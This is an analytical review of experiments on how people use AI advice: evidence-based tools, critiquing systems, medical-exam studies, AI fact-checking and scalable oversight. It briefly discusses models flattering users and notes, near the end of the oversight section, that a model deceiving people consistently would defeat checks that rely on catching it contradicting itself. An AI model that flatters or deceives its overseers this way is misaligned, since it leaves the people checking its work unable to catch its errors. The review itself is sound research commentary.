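Brier scores did not differ significantly among the groups. People who had only the evidence were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle, against 28.9 for those with a recommendation alone. To look beyond accuracy, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell a real theme from a false one (their sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before saying yes (their criterion). The criterion is

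c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false ones. Z turns each rate into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A positive c means the person leans towards saying no.

Without AI, the criterion was 1.16, meaning that people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. A recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, and a recommendation with other interpretations to explore by 0.21. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Letting people explore alternatives did little to undo the effect of seeing the AI's answer, which supports Miller's decision to leave the answer out.

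However, the shifts of 0.09 and 0.19 each have a standard error of 0.06, so the first is not clearly smaller than the second. The clear difference is between evidence without a recommendation and a recommendation with an explanation.

Benk and Miller treat the lower criterion as a bias, because someone who needs less evidence is more likely to accuse an innocent suspect. But a lower criterion may help people who start out requiring too much evidence. Suppose sensitivity is 1 (an invented value) and half the sets contain the theme. At a criterion of 1.16, a person finds 25% of the real themes and wrongly accepts 5% of the false ones, so about 60% of her answers are right. If the criterion falls by 0.34, she finds 37% and wrongly accepts 9%, and about 64% of her answers are right. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A doctor screening for melanoma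 may well want a lower criterion, while a forensic analyst may not.

They also report that people who knew more about the task did it better but shifted their criterion just as much. These people were members of the public who were good at word puzzles, so the finding is weak evidence about dermatologists.

With this study, there are four experiments to set beside each other:

| Task | How often the AI was right | Options | Brier scores with evidence in place of a recommendation |
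|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 50% | Three | Better |
| Ships | 50% | Three ports; send the Coast Guard or not | Better in some scenarios, worse in others |
| Word themes | 70% | Two | No significant difference |
| Incomes | 75% | Two | No significant difference |

Evidence improved people's scores only in the experiments with the least accurate AI, which fits the break-even calculation. But those experiments were also the ones with three options, and the tasks differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from four results which difference matters. A researcher could test the effect of accuracy by keeping the task the same and changing only how often the AI is right. Until someone does, it would be rash to assume that a tool whose model is right nine times in ten would produce the gain seen on house prices.

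### Taking the test to skin cancer

An expanded 2025 version of Le and colleagues' paper adds a study of skin-cancer diagnosis, a task with seven possible answers in which some participants may know more than the model. The study materials, *Domain 2*, outline a procedure closer to an interview than to the online experiments. Participants describe their job and their experience diagnosing skin cancer, from none to expert. They diagnose lesions with a recommendation-driven tool and a hypothesis-driven one, and rate which they prefer on a scale from −5 to 5. Then they discuss how reliable each tool seemed, whether they looked at the weights of evidence, and what they noticed in the image for themselves.

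This can show why someone might distrust the evidence, which a Brier score would not. It is less useful for deciding which tool leads to better diagnoses, because people may prefer the one that helps them less. In the meal experiment, people who liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong.

The evidence in this study comes from seven features that the software finds in images. Three of them are versions of irregular pigmentation, and two of those have the same name. If they overlap, adding up their weights could count the same patch of colour more than once, and a doctor would have trouble telling from the labels whether this had happened. Another feature is hair, which a participant with no experience of skin cancer might take as seriously as the rest.

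## Experiments in which the machine critiques a person's own answer

None of the experiments with evidence made people commit to an answer first, so the tools had no human answer to respond to. Programs that comment on a person's answer date from the 1980s, when much of medical AI consisted of expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to a case to produce a diagnosis or a plan. Irandoust (2006) explains in *Critiquing systems for decision support* that an expert system needs only a description of the problem, whereas a critiquing system also needs the person's solution and outputs comments on it.

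### Programs that commented on a doctor's plan

Perry Miller (not Tim Miller, who is behind evaluative AI) created ATTENDING, an early system that commented on plans for anaesthesia. The doctor described the patient and proposed a plan, which ATTENDING split into goals and subgoals. A plan for general anaesthesia, for example, can be split into putting the patient to sleep, placing a breathing tube and keeping her asleep, with a drug or technique for each. Starting with the top-level goals, the program used its own rules to generate a solution for each part and compared it with the doctor's choice.

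In the general design Irandoust describes, the program ignores small differences between the two solutions and turns the larger ones into readable comments. The comments might point out a mistake or an omission, or suggest an alternative.

Irandoust calls this differential critiquing, because the program works out its own answer and looks for differences from the person's. An analytical critic instead checks the person's work against a list of requirements and known faults, without producing its own answer. JANUS, a program for kitchen designers, had rules about which fittings should not go next to each other, so it could warn about a bad layout even though it could not design a kitchen. Spelling checkers similarly find errors in a document without being able to write it.

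If the doctor in the skin-lesion example enters basal cell carcinoma, a differential critic first makes its own diagnosis, say melanoma, and then comments on the disagreement. An analytical critic might instead have a rule that a recent change of colour needs an explanation whenever the diagnosis is a harmless or slow-growing condition, and it would prompt her for one whatever the lesion was.

Differential critiquing comes close to making a recommendation, because the doctor can usually infer the program's own answer. Irandoust warns that it can push people to make their work more like the program's. It can also produce objections to good answers. Two anaesthetists might choose different but equally safe plans, and a program that compares both with its own plan will criticise at least one of them. Analytical critics avoid this problem but miss any fault that their rules don't cover.

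The designers of these systems mostly had experts in mind. They wanted a critic to remind skilled people of things they knew but had overlooked, whereas a tutoring system teaches new material. They also hoped that critics could work with incomplete knowledge, since a program needs much less knowledge to detect that a diagnosis leaves one finding unexplained than to diagnose every lesion. Irandoust cites researchers who doubted that this would work for medical diagnosis, because good criticism in such a vague field itself requires complex knowledge.

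### Critiquing in the blood bank

The best early experiments involve a narrower kind of diagnosis. Some patients have antibodies that attack certain donors' red blood cells, and a laboratory must identify these antibodies before a transfusion. A technologist mixes the patient's plasma with several samples of red cells that carry known markers. If a sample with a marker doesn't react, the technologist can usually rule out the antibody against that marker, though a weak antibody may produce no visible reaction.

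In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave one group of technologists a critiquing system for identifying antibodies and another group no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the system misidentified antibodies significantly less often (p < 0.000005). Chance is an implausible explanation for that result, but the p-value doesn't measure how many mistakes the system prevented. The researchers described their study as one of the few that had evaluated critiquing.

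The control group had neither the program's comments nor the knowledge behind them, so the experiment shows only that critiquing was better than no help on these cases. A program that just named the right antibody might have done as well.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot study in which the same team compared critiquing with another form of computer help. The work dates from the 1990s, but the journal put it online in 2020. The study involved 32 certified technologists. In one design, they could ask the computer to complete parts of the analysis. In the other, they did the whole analysis themselves while the computer monitored and criticised their work. The first design led to 29% more errors than the second.

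"Brittleness" in the title means that expert systems can fail on cases their rules don't cover. If a program wrongly rules out a weak antibody, a technologist who asked it to do the elimination gets a list without the right answer, and may never look at the reactions that would have revealed the problem. A technologist who did the elimination herself has seen those reactions, so she is better able to recognise a bad comment from the computer. Guerlain and colleagues wanted to know which design kept people involved enough to use their own expertise.

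This comparison is fairer than the one with no support because both groups had help from a computer. However, technologists in the critiquing group both received comments and did more of the work themselves. Doing the work could have reduced errors even if the comments had been useless, just as answering first may help people who then see an ordinary recommendation. The computer also monitored their work during the analysis, so technologists could correct a mistake before it affected later steps, which is not possible when a critique arrives after the final answer.

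### How to isolate the effect of critique

A critique can help for at least three reasons. The person gets a second attempt at the problem, she receives new information, and the information is about her own answer. Only the third is specific to critique. An experiment could separate these reasons by asking everyone to record a first answer and then assigning people to four groups. The accuracy figures in this table are invented, and in every group 50% of first answers are right.

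| What people get after answering | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but they may answer again | 53% |
| The AI's answer | 61% |
| The AI's answer and its reasons | 64% |
| A critique of their own answer | 66% |

Accuracy would rise by 16 points in the last group. Of those, 3 would come from a second attempt, 11 from seeing the AI's answer and reasons, and 2 from getting a critique instead of an ordinary recommendation at the same moment. Researchers who ran only this group might credit the critique with all 16 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would need a large experiment.

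The critique and the reasons given for a recommendation should draw on the same facts. Otherwise the comparison will again mix up the effect of the information with the effect of how it was presented. For the skin lesion, both could mention the scarring, the asymmetry and the change of colour. The recommendation would use them to support melanoma, and the critique would use them to test the person's diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma.

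Researchers also have to decide whether the critique may reveal the AI's answer. When there are only two options, an objection to one almost inevitably reveals the other, but with seven possible diagnoses, an objection to basal cell carcinoma need not point to any one alternative. A critique that doesn't reveal the answer is less like a recommendation, but it also gives less help to a doctor who realises she is wrong and doesn't know which diagnosis to choose instead. The medical students in Lambe and colleagues' study had similar trouble picking the right diagnosis from their own lists.

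*From Text to Trust* (2025) shows why it matters to have a comparison group that sees the AI's answer. People predicted incomes and whether offenders would be arrested again, with advice from an AI model. Some also received an analysis written by a large language model, either all at once or in steps. The analysis did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance compared with the AI's advice alone. More text about a case doesn't automatically help people who already have a recommendation, so if critique helps more than a recommendation, it is probably because it focuses on the person's own answer.

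### Answers corrected and answers overturned

Language models can comment on almost any answer in plain language, without hand-written rules for each subject. But many experiments in which people answer, read a model's output and then revise do not test critique. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The questions came from 363 sample items for the US medical licensing exams. Participants answered a question, rated their confidence, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answer and rating.

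Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. However, the models wrote their analyses in advance, and their instructions contained the clinical question but not the participant's answer. The instructions asked them to analyse the case and recommend what to do, which left any comparison with the first answer to the participant. The experiment therefore tested the human-first order with a recommendation and an explanation, and the 12-point gain is not evidence for critique.

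It also isn't clear how much of the gain came from the analysis, because no group answered twice without seeing it. No one saw only the model's chosen answer, so the study can't separate the value of the answer from that of the reasons.

On average across the eight models in the study, 2.81% of all answers went from right to wrong. Accuracy still rose by 12 points, so about 15% must have gone from wrong to right. The 2.81% looks small partly because it is a share of all answers, including those that were wrong at first. Of the first answers that were right, about 6% became wrong.

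Whether the model had the right answer made a large difference:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers that became right | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| Right first answers that became wrong | 5.6% | 10.3% |

Cheng and colleagues' participants were much harder to mislead than those in Chen and colleagues' experiment on meals for diabetics, who gave up 46% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Their medical training and the form of the advice may both have helped. Chen and colleagues' participants first saw a bare suggestion, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants read an argument that they could check against what they knew. The tasks differ too much for us to tell which mattered more.

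The 17.4% is surprising at first, because these people answered correctly after reading an analysis that had the wrong answer. The analysis may have included a fact that they used better than the model did. Some of them probably did better because it was their second attempt.

The 5.6% is the most interesting figure for designing a critique. Each question had only one right answer, so these people agreed with the model and still switched to a wrong answer. They must have misread the analysis or been distracted by part of it. In an example from the paper, a participant correctly answered a question about cervical cancer, then changed the answer after reading that the virus disrupts "normal cell cycle regulation", a phrase that seemed to point to another option. Starting the critique with a statement that the participant's answer fitted the case might prevent some of these mistakes, but Cheng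 and colleagues didn't test this.

### Counting changes is not enough

Raees and Papangelis note that many researchers report the switch fraction, the share of first answers that people change after seeing advice. It does not reveal whether the changes were improvements. Cheng and colleagues' results show how badly it can mislead. People changed 31.2% of their answers after reading Claude Haiku 4.5's analysis and 30.9% after reading one from a small version of Llama 3.1 that got only half its questions right. The switch fractions are almost identical, but the effects were different:

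| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small Llama 3.1 version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 31.2% | 30.9% |
| Wrong to right | 20.0% | 15.1% |
| Right to wrong | 1.2% | 6.6% |

After reading GPT-5.1's analysis, people changed 25.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 2.4% from right to wrong. The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. The figures for individual models are imprecise, since a figure of 1.2% seems to represent one answer out of about 80. But the pattern is plausible, because the better models usually produced larger net gains.

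Cheng and colleagues are mainly interested in wording. They define rhetorical misalignment as a model presenting information in a way that leads people to worse decisions than a perfectly rational reader would make with the same information. In symbols, they measure the loss as

loss = R* − R

where R* is the rational reader's expected payoff and R is the actual reader's. This definition sets a very high standard. A tired doctor who skips half of a perfectly worded analysis will also fall short of R*, so the loss can't all be blamed on the wording.

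Their evidence from people has a similar weakness, because participants explained why they had changed their answers after learning the correct ones. The researchers judged that 58.9% of the explanations they could classify involved deference to the AI as an authority. But someone who has just found out that she abandoned a right answer may be quick to blame the AI's confident tone.

To test wording by itself, Cheng and colleagues had models write analyses from the same set of facts. They then used another language model to simulate two readers of these analyses, one instructed to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common human biases. The two readers disagreed on 1.1% of questions with GPT-5.1's text and on 16.0% with text from the small Llama version. This suggests that wording can matter, especially with weaker models, but it is poor evidence of how much wording matters to doctors,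 because the biased reader was instructed to be biased.

### A devil's advocate without the answer

A machine can also challenge people without knowing more than they do. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 414 people in groups of three. Each group used a text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The right choice was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each candidate had ten ratings, but each person saw only six, four of which the whole group saw. Each person's information favored a different candidate, so the group had to pool its information to find the right one.

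The language model read the chat but had no access to the ratings. After new messages, it rated the helpfulness of three possible contributions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message presenting an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote that message. It wrote to the whole group in one version and privately to one person in the other.

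With either version of the model, 56.5% of groups made the right choice, compared with 32.6% without it. The groups already had all the information they needed. The model could not have given anyone the answer, so this gain, unlike the one in the medical exam study, can't have come from a recommendation.

The experiment still doesn't show that the criticism was what helped. Nearly everyone in the groups with the model received a summary, and most also received a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also had no group that saw an AI's answer after its members first agreed. If the aim is to choose the best candidate, an AI with all the ratings could have added them up.

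Another problem is that the researchers counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. They also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice, which is odd if the main effect was to stop people agreeing too soon. Some of the gain may have come from persuading a third member to join two who were already right. But groups that shared a facilitator also mentioned an average of 2.3 of the private ratings for the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without the model, so better sharing of information probably contributed.

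A doctor working alone may have less to gain from this kind of challenge than three people with different information. An objection raised regardless of whether she is right can help only if she knows something she hasn't used. Students in Lambe and colleagues' study showed no gain from reconsidering alone.

Asking questions is a gentler way to challenge someone, but the AI's questions brought no clear gain in Chen and colleagues' small experiment.

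### Critics that flatter and critics that find fault

The value of a critique depends on how the critic treats right and wrong answers. Let d be the share of wrong answers it objects to, and f the share of right answers it objects to. If a is the person's accuracy before the critique, then

final accuracy = a × (1 − f × s) + (1 − a) × d × r

where s is the chance that she gives up a right answer after an objection and r is the chance that she replaces a wrong one with the right one. This simple version assumes that she keeps her answer whenever the critic approves of it. Suppose the doctor is right 60% of the time, gives up half of her right answers when the critic objects, and corrects 40% of her wrong ones. With invented values for three critics, the results are:

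| Critic | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Chance she is wrong after an objection | Chance she is wrong after approval | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 10% | 84% | 13% | 70% |
| Flattering | 30% | 2% | 91% | 32% | 64% |
| Over-critical | 95% | 60% | 51% | 8% | 57% |

The flattering critic still makes her slightly more accurate, because its rare objections are usually correct. But she is wrong in almost a third of the cases it approves, and its approval may make her more confident about sending the patient home. A study that measured only final accuracy would miss this added confidence, which is a good reason to ask people for probabilities and calculate a Brier score.

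The over-critical critic catches nearly every mistake but leaves her worse off than if she had worked alone. Its objections give her little information because it also objects to most right answers. In practice she might learn to ignore it, which would protect her right answers, but she would also lose the benefit of its correct objections.

There is better evidence that language models flatter people than that they criticize them too much. Cheng and colleagues cite several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with opinions that users express. Sycophancy could not affect their own participants, because the models never saw the participants' answers. A model that critiques a person's actual answer has to see it, and may then agree with it. The 2026 study of clinicians' input to a diagnostic assistant found the same risk in medicine.

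Over-critical comments were already a concern with the older differential critics. Irandoust mentions a planning tool for San Francisco's water department that addressed this by presenting its own solution as an alternative to the user's plan. This approach suits decisions with several good answers, but it turns the critique back into a recommendation.

People who defend their first answers will reject good objections, which lowers r in the formula. Irandoust reports a suggestion that people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than from a colleague because nobody else needs to know about it. If so, a hospital that logged every objection for managers to read could lose that advantage.

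Developers can measure d and f before any doctor uses a tool. They would take cases with known diagnoses and submit each one twice, once with the right diagnosis as the doctor's answer and once with a plausible wrong one. A flattering model would approve too many of the wrong answers, and an over-critical one would object to too many of the right ones. Having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer might reduce flattery, because her answer then can't influence the model's diagnosis. But this makes the model a differential critic, and its comments may again, in effect, give her the model's own diagnosis.

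## Experiments in which people check claims and AI output

People also have to judge work an AI has already done. Developers pay raters to mark a model's answers as good or bad, then use the marks to train the model. Suppose a chatbot's answer includes the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932". The rater has to decide between two hypotheses, that the sentence is accurate and that it isn't.

A doctor can diagnose a lesion before seeing the model's diagnosis, but a rater has to read a sentence before she can judge it. She can still answer first in two ways. She can answer the question herself before reading the chatbot's answer, for example by saying when she thinks a bridge opened. Or, if a second AI checks the sentence, she can record her verdict before seeing the second AI's. If she sees an AI's verdict first, she may anchor on it, just as a doctor may anchor on a model's diagnosis.

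The goal of much of this research is to find ways for people to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, often with help from AI. The researchers call this scalable or amplified oversight.

### Checking a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people checking a model that they knew was usually right. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each, they gave their own answer with a probability, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Before the discussion, half of them read arguments that the model had written for both answers. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's initial answers, collected beforehand, were right on exactly three of each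 person's four.

Before the discussion, people were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's first guesses.

People did much worse when the first guess was wrong. Of their 192 answers in those cases, 72 were right, or 38%, which implies about 82% accuracy in the other cases. The 38% overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model's replies supported the right answer during the discussion. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies.

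Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. But in an exploratory analysis, it improved accuracy when the model's first guess was wrong, and the researchers found no matching drop when the guess was right. If accuracy did not drop at all when the guess was right, the four-point overall difference would mean a gain of about 16 points when it was wrong.

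The arguments seem to have weakened the pull of the model's answer. The odds that people gave to the model's first guess typically grew about fivefold without the arguments and threefold with them. Because the model was usually right, this extra caution had a cost. People who had read the arguments had worse Brier scores, 0.376 against 0.329. (These scores apparently add up the gaps for both options, in which case always saying 50% would score 0.5 and not 0.25.)

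In the second study, participants had more time, better pay and access to the internet. The 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, spent about 20 minutes on online research and gave a third. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

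The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would send a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, after participants did their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who finds that several statements in a long answer are true may become surer of its conclusion, even if the conclusion is false.

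Another possible explanation is that online sources are also misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so people might have chosen the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's. Ruling this out would take a large group doing the same research without AI, and the study had only ten such people. They were right 73% of the time, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Most people in the larger group scored close to GPT-4's own 75%, as one would expect if they had adopted most of its answers.

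Participants in both studies recorded their own answer first, but this did not protect them from being misled by the model. At least in the first study, many of those answers were little better than guesses, so people had no real view of their own to compare with the model's output.

### Evidence without a verdict

If an AI's conclusion biases the way people look for evidence, a tool could supply the evidence and leave out the conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chatbot. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as the fact-checker's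 confidence.

The AI's verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters working without it were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

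The researchers then varied what raters saw, with about 70 people in each of ten groups. These are some of the results for the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
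| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences. As in the house-price experiment, when the AI was right, people who saw evidence without its conclusion were less accurate than people who saw both. But they were still more accurate than people with no help, and when the AI was wrong, they were no less accurate than people with no help. The quotations came word for word from websites, so they could be sound even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them, an advantage that weights of evidence taken from a model's own predictions don't have.

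The verdict did the most harm when shown with something that made it more persuasive. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with a confidence score, but no reasoning or quotations, also did significantly worse than unaided raters, while those who saw only the verdict did not.

Jain and colleagues' result for opposite verdicts looks less encouraging than Recchia and colleagues' finding that arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but the two studies used different comparison groups. Jain and colleagues' comparison group had no AI, while Recchia and colleagues' had talked to a model that usually defended its own answer. In both studies, hearing both sides may have cancelled some of the AI's influence. That helps people the AI would otherwise mislead, but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate than they would be alone.

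Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. The majority vote was right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combining it with the AI's verdicts on the others gave 91.3% accuracy overall. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate on the low-confidence sentences.

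### Too much confidence in one's own judgement

People can also give an AI's verdict too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had online participants judge whether statements were true, with incentives for accuracy. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers call this estimate x, and V(x) is the chance that a person who sees it judges the statement correctly. If the estimates are calibrated, statements that the AI rates 90% likely are true 90% of the time. Someone who simply follows the AI is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so people respond too little to the AI when

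V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

This was the case when the AI was confident. The researchers found that people gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, or odds of 19:1, and the checker remembers something that is four times as likely if the statement is false as if it is true. If her memory and the AI's estimate are independent, the odds should fall to 19:4, a probability of 83%. If she treats her memory as ten times stronger evidence than it is, the odds fall to 19:40, or 32%, and she rejects a statement that is probably true.

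People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the effort account predicts, but this made their own information only slightly less accurate.

Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on AI when checking facts, while Agarwal and colleagues found that they relied on it too little. Both can be true, because the same person could follow an unsure AI into errors and still overrule a confident one too often. Jain and colleagues looked at sentences on which the AI was unsure, and asked whether a wrong verdict made people less accurate than they would have been alone. Agarwal and colleagues compared people's accuracy with that of a confident AI, counting both the cases it got right and those it got wrong.

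They used V(x) to predict how accurate people would be under five policies, then tested the policies in a second experiment. All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Under the best policy, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its estimate. Hiding the estimate in those remaining cases made no significant difference, because an uncertain estimate gives people little information. But when people decided every case, they were significantly more accurate with the estimate than without it.

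The best policy was also about as accurate as an ideal formula for combining people's own assessments with the AI's. So if the AI could decide the cases it was confident about, asking people for their assessments and passing them to the AI would improve accuracy very little in this task.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Checking a longer piece of AI work takes more than looking up one fact. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied writing tasks in which GPT-4o had produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five of these tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans, either a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps, and each error carried over into the draft.

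Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready both were to use. One group then had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. Because participants had already rated the AI's work before answering any questions, the questions could make them reconsider accepting it but couldn't prevent a first impression.

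Over-reliance, which here meant accepting flawed work, was lowest with assumption questions and highest with what-if questions, and the only significant difference was between these two. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that assumption questions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but this comparison doesn't show that they were better than no questions.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, is hard to interpret because two of its results reverse the unadjusted ones. Adjusted accuracy is 33% with assumption questions and 52% with none, although assumption questions had the highest accuracy before adjustment. People also do better on the flawed plans in this analysis, but worse in the unadjusted results. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally coded mistakes as correct answers, in which case assumption questions would have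 cut mistakes from 52% to 33%. Even then, the evidence would be mixed, because one test of this difference is significant (p = 0.002) and another, which corrects for multiple comparisons, is not (p = 0.33).

The researchers measured trust by whether people changed their readiness rating after the questions. Assumption questions led to more changes than what-if questions or no questions, but these differences were not significant after the researchers adjusted for individual differences. The measure counts changes in either direction, so it can't show whether people's trust became better justified.

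Participants' ratings of how much the design made them think critically did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants found the two kinds of question together more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people, who each tried assumption questions, what-if questions and no questions. Seven thought the assumption questions best supported critical thinking, five chose the what-if questions and nobody chose the version without questions. Both kinds of question led people to go back to the plan and the source material, which some had barely looked at. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. The assumption question led them to notice that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source.

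### Supervising a more capable system

When an AI is more accurate than the people checking it, they can improve on it only in cases where it is wrong and they are right. If a procedure could pick out all of those cases,

best possible accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases where the AI is wrong and people are right

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of the participants was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have given an accuracy of about 78%. Choosing by confidence gave only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

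On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong, so seeing two options mainly helped people adopt right answers.

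Another design split each question into parts and gave people the parts the model was unsure about. This helped with some kinds of question but not with spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the parts dealt with what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results: people who could ask a model questions did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy takes no skill at judging the model's claims, and it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every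 question the participants can.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen in their task if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. It would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This projection assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

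Hiding an AI's verdict may not remove its influence if people can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who has to decide whether a powerful model's statement that it shares human values is true. The evaluator already knows the model's answer, and may believe it because the model is right about so much else.

### Questions with known answers

Researchers need to know the right answers in order to score people's judgements. They can imitate supervising a more capable system by giving non-experts questions that experts can answer, as Recchia and colleagues did with law and surgery. These experiments test whether people can catch errors in subjects they don't know, but they can't include errors that nobody recognises, which would be the hardest part of supervising a system that surpasses every expert.

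The answers that researchers treat as right may also be wrong. Jain and colleagues took theirs from careful human raters. If the AI found a fact that those raters had missed, the researchers would count its verdict as an error and score anyone who overruled it as correct. This should happen more often as AI systems improve, and it would make human checkers look more useful than they are.

Some of these methods also use known answers to set their cut-offs. Jain and colleagues set the cut-off for handing sentences to people at 62% because it was among the values that gave the highest accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences, which probably makes the result look slightly too good. Xu and colleagues set their cut-offs on one part of their data and tested them on another. For questions that nobody can answer, developers would have to choose a cut-off using easier questions and would have no direct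 way to check that it still worked on the harder ones.

The models that people checked had no instructions to mislead anyone, except when researchers told them to argue for a particular answer or plant an error. Many people who caught GPT-3.5's errors did so by getting it to contradict itself. This would not work on a model that deceived people competently or was wrong but consistent, because it would not contradict itself.

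## Experiments that test what people learn

Most of the experiments so far scored answers people gave with an AI's help or just after reading its output. People can do well on such tests by copying a good model, without learning anything.

A trial in a Turkish high school found a wide gap between how students did with AI and how they did later without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared three ways of practising mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot that would give answers. The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge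 at Wharton.

According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than students with a textbook and no AI, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. When all the students then took a test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. The practice results alone would therefore have overstated how much GPT Tutor helped students learn.

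Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base, the ordinary chatbot, as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm. Unlike GPT Base, it withheld answers and gave hints that teachers had helped design, but the trial can't show which of these differences protected the students.

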